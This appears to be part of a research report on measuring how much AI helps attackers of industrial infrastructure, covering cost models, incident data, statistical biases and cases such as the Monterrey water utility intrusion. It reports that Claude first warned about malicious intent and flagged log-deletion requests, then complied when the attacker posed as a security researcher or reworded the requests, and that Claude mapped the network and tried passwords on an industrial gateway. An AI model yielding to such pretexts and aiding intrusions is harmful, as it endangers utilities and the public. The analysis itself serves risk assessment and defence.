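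### What each stage costs an attacker

Incident datasets offer much larger samples than trials, but they mostly cover attacks on ordinary computer networks. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, involving actors from over 20 countries. They also used Mandiant's timelines of real break-ins.

The team divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives", the stage in which attackers do what they came for. To find out which stages are expensive without AI, the team combined these timelines with a survey of experts. Ten experts estimated the relative cost of each stage in 13 past attacks, including Stuxnet and the 2015 attack in Ukraine. Stages that reach the team's 10 percent threshold are the bottlenecks on which it tests AI. The saving on the whole attack depends on two numbers:

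> share of total cost saved = stage's share of the cost × fraction of that stage's cost that AI saves

If developing malware accounts for 40 percent of an attack's cost and AI halves that expense, the attack becomes 20 percent cheaper. The analyst can work this out without knowing the total, which is a great advantage for industrial attacks because no technical investigation has produced a budget for one. But the experts' estimates of these shares are guesses, and for Stuxnet they depend on the same few public reports as any other estimate.

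The 10 percent rule can also miss savings that are spread over many stages. In an invented example, malware takes 40 percent of the cost, exploiting a flaw takes 25 percent, and the other five stages take 7 percent each. Only the first two are bottlenecks under the rule, and halving both would save 32.5 percent. Making the other five free would save 35 percent, but a test of the bottlenecks wouldn't detect that saving.

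An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 or 12 of the team's 50 challenges (versions of the paper differ). It did best at avoiding detection, solving 40 percent of those challenges, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, solving about 6 percent. That ranking is no longer a guide to current models, given how many vulnerabilities Claude Mythos Preview has found.

With 12,000 attempts, the sampling error is tiny. If a tenth of them concerned reconnaissance, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. But the dataset covers only what attackers asked an AI model to do. It has no comparison group of attackers who worked without one, and an attempt to use AI doesn't show that the AI helped. The attempts are also mostly irrelevant to the physical stage of an attack. The examples that Rodriguez and colleagues give for actions on objectives are finding sensitive documents,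 automating logins and copying email, none of which involves machinery.

Ransomware attacks on industrial companies are somewhat closer to infrastructure sabotage. The criminals have to get into the network of a manufacturer or utility and move through it, as a saboteur would, and there are far more cases. Ignoring clustering, the 95 percent interval for Kaspersky's quarterly count of 163 confirmed industrial incidents of all kinds is about 139 to 190, so the upper bound is only 1.4 times the lower. For the seven physical disruptions, it is five times the lower. Incidents from before late 2022 also provide a comparison without modern AI, though better reporting and the spread of remote access have changed the numbers since.

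Ransomware attacks resemble cyber-physical attacks only up to the point where the attacker reaches the control system. Ransomware can stop a factory by encrypting its order system, or managers can shut down operations as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021. Counting such a stoppage as a successful cyber-physical attack would wrongly imply that the criminals needed process knowledge. Ransomware is therefore a reasonable reference class for entering and crossing an office network, but a poor one for later steps. Because the published cases are mainly successes, they can't show how often even the early steps fail.

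### Do capability tests predict harm?

A model may be able to do something harmful without anyone using it for that purpose. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), both at Cisco, object that researchers often treat a solved hacking challenge as direct evidence of risk. They argue that a risk estimate also needs to establish how often attackers would adopt the capability and how much harm would follow. Adoption depends on whether AI cuts attackers' costs, lets them run more attacks at once, reduces the skill they need and helps them evade defences.

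Their best example is phishing, which did not appear to surge after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, even though language models can easily write convincing emails. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Writing the emails was probably not what limited the criminals. Convincing writing may even be the wrong skill to measure, since some scammers are thought to write clumsy messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply.

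The same could happen with infrastructure if attackers lack a motive or can already get in with factory passwords. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that phishing figures from the first year after ChatGPT can't rule out slower adoption. Their own case study judged AI assistants a moderate risk, but none of its 100 test questions covered getting into a network or moving between its computers, two of the steps needed to sabotage a well-defended plant.

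Murray and colleagues cite this objection and agree that capability tests alone don't measure how attackers behave. They keep the tests but treat each score as an indicator for one factor in the risk formula, such as the chance of completing a step. Trials and incident reports can also serve as indicators.

This answers the complaint that a benchmark score doesn't measure risk, but it leaves open the harder question of where the adoption figures come from. A benchmark can't measure whether criminals will change their methods, so experts have to guess, and experts in 2022 could easily have predicted a wave of AI phishing. Murray and colleagues concede that there is little data on AI-linked harm to check their models against. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the number of attackers and attempts, and less to the chance of success once somebody has decided to attack with AI, which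 a realistic test can measure quite directly.

### One estimate from several sources

No single source covers a whole attack on a plant, but an analyst could use a different one for each part of the estimate.

| Part of the estimate | Possible source | Comparison without AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers and attempts | Incident counts | Years before useful AI | Wars and reporting also change the counts |
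| Movement through the office network | Trial by Aguirre and colleagues; ransomware timelines | Yes, in the trial | No active defenders in the trial |
| Crossing into the control system | Reconstructed attacks; Cooling Tower | Only the older attacks | Very few cases |
| Manipulating the process | SWaT contests; PLCBench | The 2016 contest | Teams received plant details; small processes |
| Damage | Past outages | Mostly | No very large events |

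Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step can give a badly wrong overall rate if success at one step is related to success at another. Suppose half of all utilities are weakly defended, and attackers there complete each of three steps 90 percent of the time, while at the other half they complete each step only 10 percent of the time (all figures in this part are invented). The average for each step is 50 percent, so multiplying the averages from separate studies of the three steps would give an overall success rate of 12.5 percent. The true rate is 36.5 percent, because the attackers who get through the first step are mostly at weakly defended utilities, where the next two steps are also easy. With seven steps, the estimate would be 0.8 percent and the true rate 24 percent.

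The error doesn't cancel out of the uplift ratio. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at each of the three steps from 90 to 95 percent at weak utilities and from 10 to 20 percent at strong ones. The average chance per step rises from 50 to 57.5 percent, and multiplying these averages across the three steps suggests that attacks succeed about 1.5 times as often. The true ratio is only about 1.2, because most successes happen at weak utilities, where AI had little room to improve the odds.

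Combining success rates from different groups can produce an error in the other direction. A ransomware gang might get through an office network 60 percent of the time, and contest teams with the plant's plans might manipulate the process 50 percent of the time. The product is 30 percent, but it describes an attacker with the gang's hacking skill and the contestants' knowledge of the plant. If the gang could manipulate the process only 2 percent of the time, its true chance would be 1.2 percent.

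Analysts can reduce these errors by making separate estimates for weak and strong utilities, and for each type of attacker, before averaging. Murray and colleagues mention Bayesian networks, which represent how one event changes the probability of another. Their own method combines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its estimated range. Simulation alone doesn't remove the errors, because drawing each factor independently still treats the factors as unrelated.

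The industrial trial described above could measure the error if some participants attempted the entire chain while others started at each later stage. The researchers could multiply the success rates from the separate starts to predict the success rate for the entire chain, then compare that prediction with the share of full-chain participants who completed it.

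## AI-assisted intrusions as new cases

Intrusions by real attackers who use AI could supply the "with AI" half of an uplift estimate because they involve real networks, whereas agents in a laboratory attack simulated plants and participants in a trial attack targets that researchers built. The best-documented such intrusion against an infrastructure operator is probably the one at Monterrey's water utility.

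### What happened in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations. In late February, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security recovered a large amount of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to help examine the part about the water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 artifacts, most of them AI-generated malicious scripts that the attacker used in the break-ins.

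The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude map it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between control systems and office computers and lets staff monitor and control equipment from a web page. The attacker had given it no industrial context, according to Dragos, but Claude identified the gateway's purpose and rated the server a valuable target. A single password protected the page. Claude read the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker breached the control systems.

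Claude also wrote the attacker's main tool for use inside the network, a 17,000-line script with 49 modules based on publicly available techniques. A separate program for controlling compromised computers went from a basic version to a professional one within two days.

OpenAI's models played a smaller role. According to Dragos, they processed stolen data and produced structured output in Spanish. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, OpenAI confirms that the attacker used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise content from the compromised systems, and says that other companies' models carried out the campaign.

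Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) says the attacker presented the requests as legitimate bug hunting. SC Media reports that Claude also flagged requests to delete logs and command histories, and that the attacker got around this by posing as an authorised security researcher. Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

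### What investigators saw and what they inferred

The table grades the main claims about Monterrey on the same scale as the reconstructed attacks.

| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of the recovered scripts | Observed | The recovered material |
| Claude singled out the gateway without industrial context | Observed, if the recovered material is complete | The same |
| The attacker did not breach the control systems | Inferred | No sign of a breach in the evidence |
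| The attacker knew nothing about OT | Inferred | They showed no such knowledge |
| AI cut days or weeks of tool development to hours | Inferred | Comparison with typical manual work |
| Without AI, the attacker would have ignored the gateway | Guessed | Nobody can observe the alternative |

Dragos writes in its blog post that the attacker "did not demonstrate meaningful knowledge" of industrial systems. On the download page for its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, it makes the stronger claim that the attacker "had no meaningful OT knowledge". The blog's wording is safer, because an attacker who knew what a gateway was would have had little reason to explain it to Claude.

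Accounts also differ over who decided to attack the gateway. According to Dragos' download page, the AI started developing a way in without being asked. Help Net Security reports that the attacker was looking for data to steal, learned from Claude that the network contained an industrial interface, and then told Claude to attack it.

An attacker who had noticed the server could have looked up the product in a search engine. But someone hunting for taxpayer records might well have skipped a server that held none, whereas a model that maps a network can assess every server on it, so AI plausibly caused the attempt. If it did, it increased the number of attempts, but the case provides no evidence that it improved the chance of success.

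The labour AI saved is hard to judge from the script's length. Without AI, the attacker would have downloaded existing tools that do many of the same things, since the techniques were public. The saving should therefore be measured against the time needed to find, combine and adapt those tools, which Dragos' "days or weeks" may describe quite well. Writing all 17,000 lines by hand would take a programmer 170 working days at an illustrative rate of 100 lines a day, but the attacker would not have needed to do that.

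The number of attackers is uncertain. Expert Insights describes a solo hacker, while Live Science reports that Gambit blamed a small group. This affects where the operation falls on RAND's scale, because the two lowest levels describe one person working alone. Gambit counts nine government victims, while Dragos counts 11 plus the utility. According to SC Media, Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach.

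For the risk formula, the Monterrey intrusion provides one failed attempt to cross into the control system. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0 to 97.5 percent, so the case hardly constrains that rate. The attacker never reached a pump or a valve, so the intrusion can't show whether Claude would have supplied the process knowledge needed to damage one.

### AI-generated scripts for Siemens controllers

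*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published in August 2026 by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, describes attackers who had moved closer to industrial machinery. It reports that they searched for exposed Siemens controllers, used AI to write scripts from public information about the controllers' weaknesses, and disguised the scripts as monitoring software. The most targeted sectors included energy, water and chemicals. The attackers were testing and refining their methods against particular controller models.

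The attackers wrote data to controllers as well as reading it. The agencies think this may have been reconnaissance, testing or preparation for later disruption. They don't say whether the controllers were running plants at the time or what the changed values did. They list operational impacts that unauthorised access "could" cause, but don't confirm that any process stopped or any machine was damaged. They also don't name the attackers or say how many victims there were.

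The agencies state as fact that AI generated the scripts but don't explain how they know. They might have good evidence, such as recovered prompts, account records from an AI company, or information from intelligence sources. They might also have judged from the style of the code, which is weaker evidence because programmers can write code that looks like a model's, or edit a model's code until it looks human-written. Security companies often have only stylistic clues. For example, Help Net Security describes attacks on Russian defence companies in which the group GOFFEE used modules with features typical of code from language models. Outsiders can't tell how likely the agencies are to be wrong without knowing which kind of evidence they had.

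The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to develop such scripts, but they give no times with or without it. The attackers used a free software library that handles communication with Siemens controllers, so a competent programmer had a head start even without AI. As an invented example, if the whole operation would take such a programmer 400 hours without AI, including 16 to write the script, and a model cut those 16 hours to 2, AI would save 3.5 percent of the work. For somebody who can't program at all, getting the same script from AI could determine whether they attack or give up. The advisory doesn't describe the attackers' skill, so either case is possible.

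### AI in the attacks on American water systems

The advisory appeared weeks after the July attacks on American water systems, and press coverage soon connected the two. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, links them because PLCs played a key role in the water attacks and the AI-generated scripts also targeted PLCs. This link is weak because the July targets included Rockwell controllers, and scripts for Siemens equipment would not work on those. The agencies describe the Siemens activity as one part of a wider threat to PLCs, but they do not connect the scripts to the July attacks.

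The details officials have confirmed about the July attacks mostly concern access and effects. In Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, attackers shut down the controls for the well and the treatment plant, and for a time the city had only the water in its tower, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). Nine systems in Michigan also reported attacks. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* covers the attacks in both states and does not mention AI.

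No prompt, chat log or AI-written script from the July attacks appears to be public. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, the later research on CyberAv3ngers also explains the group's access to water utilities without AI, through exposed controllers and ordinary engineering software. It is also uncertain whether this group carried out the July attacks. US officials told the New York Times that Iran was likely responsible, but called the assessment preliminary and warned that the attackers might be posing as Iranians (Volz and Londoño (2026), in *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems*).

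Similar information is missing for a British incident. The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a power plant in Britain, but the type of plant and the devices involved remained unknown. Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. Even if they were, that would not show that AI contributed to either incident.

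The July attackers may still have used AI. They would have done so on their own computers, and the utility's records show only a connection and a changed password, which would look the same whether a person or a model wrote the script. Someone involved in such a large campaign very likely asked a language model something, but the records can't confirm it, so an analyst should record AI use in these attacks as unknown.

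Nothing published since September seems to have added a case as well documented as Monterrey. HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘* reports that Dragos' chief executive still used Monterrey as his example of an AI-assisted attacker moving from IT to OT at a press briefing in Japan on 20 November. The security company Frenos, which had tested AI models on planning infrastructure attacks, also cited Monterrey. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* also mentions the October attack on French refrigerators, but attributes AI use only to the attacker in the Monterrey case.

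### Which AI use investigators discover

Scripts and prompts recovered in the Monterrey case can show what the attacker asked for, what failed and how the tools changed between versions, for the stages the case covers. Investigators of Stuxnet and other older attacks lacked this evidence and had to work out the attackers' methods from finished programs.

Such evidence exists only when someone discovers the AI use. An attacker who uses a commercial model leaves records with the company that runs it, but one who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware does not, and a disciplined group will delete its scripts and conversations. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers and users of Claude and GPT.

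Invented figures show how this could distort an estimate. Of 100 AI-assisted intrusions, careless attackers carry out 50 and careful attackers carry out the other 50. Investigators discover the AI use in 20 percent of the careless group's intrusions and 2 percent of the careful group's, or ten cases and one case. If AI makes careless attackers five times faster and careful ones 1.5 times faster, the average speedup is 4.7 times in the eleven known cases but 3.25 times across all 100. The known cases would instead understate the average speedup if skilled attackers gained the most, as they did in the Hack The Box contest.

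Attackers' own records can also mislead. A script shows only what someone tried to do, and a model's summary of its work may be wrong, so investigators need the victim's logs to confirm what happened. Second-hand accounts can add to the confusion. CovertSwarm, a security firm, considers it extremely unlikely that Claude found working passwords on the open internet during the Mexican campaign, and suspects that a security company's marketing confused choosing which passwords to try with finding them. It thinks the attacker may have supplied stolen passwords, or Claude may have guessed some from common patterns. An analyst who took the original claim literally would credit the model with a capability it had not shown.

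### Many reports of the same intrusion

Several public sources describe the Monterrey intrusion, but they count as one case because they all rely on evidence that Gambit Security recovered and Dragos helped to analyse. In *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, WaterISAC tells water utilities that AI is expanding the pool of attackers who can target industrial systems, but it gives Dragos' blog post as its original source. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) is an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, consisting of a short AI-generated summary and a classification. The AI Incident Database, another public collection, reproduces Gambit's blog post, *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), as a report on the wider campaign.

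Companies also benefit from particular interpretations of that evidence. Dragos sells software for monitoring industrial networks, and it concludes from Monterrey that utilities relying only on prevention are increasingly at risk. But a preventive measure, a password the attacker could not guess, stopped them at the gateway. Monitoring might have caught the intruder earlier, in the office network, so the advice is reasonable, but this case is not strong evidence for it. A page advertising the full report calls the incident the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment" (Dragos), which is a generous description because the attacker's attempts to log in to the gateway failed.

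The head of another security firm, Red Sift, goes further in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, claiming that generative AI lowers the barrier to entry "almost to zero". However, the Monterrey attacker did not get past that barrier. AI companies have the opposite incentive, and OpenAI stresses in its statement that summarising large amounts of data also has legitimate uses.

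Dragos has a commercial interest in alarming findings. That doesn't make its claims false, but the findings that run against this interest are probably the most reliable part of its account. It reports that the attacker never reached the control systems, that the techniques were familiar, and that it has not seen AI autonomously disrupting infrastructure in real attacks.

### Losing the comparison without AI

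Even with many AI-assisted cases, an analyst would need attacks carried out without AI for comparison. Old attacks are one source, but equipment and defences have changed since. Recent attacks with no known AI use would be a better match, except that some of those attackers may have used AI without being detected.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers succeed 30 percent of the time with AI and 10 percent without it, so the true uplift is threefold. The table shows the effect of increasing hidden AI use in the group the analyst believes to be AI-free.

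| Share of the "AI-free" group that secretly used AI | Apparent success rate without AI | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 10 percent | 3.0 times |
| 25 percent | 15 percent | 2.0 times |
| 50 percent | 20 percent | 1.5 times |
| 90 percent | 28 percent | 1.1 times |

By the last row, AI would appear to barely matter, although it still triples an attacker's chances. The estimate falls because more attackers use AI, even though it helps each of them as much as before.

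Even perfect detection of AI use would help only for a while. Once most attackers use AI, those who don't will be an unusual group. Some may be experts who see no need for it, and others may avoid commercial models because they fear the company's records could expose them. Comparing them with everyone else would mix the effect of AI with differences in skill and caution. Controlled trials can still create a group without AI, but its members would not be actual attackers.

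Detailed logs are a partial substitute within a single intrusion. When a model refuses a request or its script fails, investigators can see what the attacker does next and how long it takes. If the attacker finishes the step by hand in an hour, AI would have saved at most about an hour. If they give up, the step may have been beyond them without help. In the Mexican campaign, the attacker reworded requests that Claude had objected to. Such delays would measure how well the safeguards worked rather than how much the attacker needed AI. A switch to another model would also not show how long the step would take without AI.

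### What investigators would need to record

The August advisory lists the details victims should report: the date, time and place of the incident, the type of activity, the number of people affected, the equipment used, and a contact. The list includes nothing about AI. An incident record designed for estimating uplift would need more information, much of which is missing even from Dragos' published summary of Monterrey, a well-described case.

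| Field | What to record | Monterrey, from Dragos' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Time per stage | Hours of work, with waiting counted separately | Claude identified the gateway within hours; one tool took two days |
| Prior skill | What the attacker could already do, and how investigators know | No OT knowledge shown; hacking skill not described |
| Model used | Version, connected tools and active safeguards | Claude and GPT models, without versions |
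| Human corrections | How often a person fixed or redirected the model's work | No count |
| Failed attempts | Refusals, broken scripts and abandoned routes | Passwords failed at the gateway; no totals |
| Evidence of AI use | Prompts, account records, code style or an unsupported claim | Recovered material, mostly AI-generated scripts |
| Physical effect | What the victim's own records confirm | No sign that the attacker reached the control systems |

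Records of a stage's duration should include the time spent correcting the model's output. Suppose a stage took ten hours, of which the model worked for two and the attacker spent eight checking and repairing its output. A faster model would save little time, but a more reliable one could save most of the ten hours. This wouldn't be clear from the total alone. Failed attempts also matter, because they are part of the effort behind a success and because a model that fails often may alert the defenders.

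No single organisation could complete the record. AI companies hold the prompts, timestamps and refusals, including those from attackers who never reached a victim. The utility has the network and controller logs, if it kept any. Investigators may have the recovered tools. All three could combine their data privately and publish only durations, counts and broad categories, which would give analysts what they need without revealing how to carry out an attack.

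The field for evidence of AI use should also distinguish incidents where investigators looked for AI and found none from those where nobody looked. A small utility will rarely know what software attackers ran on their own computers, so most entries would be marked "not checked". Analysts could then exclude those incidents from the group of attacks without AI.
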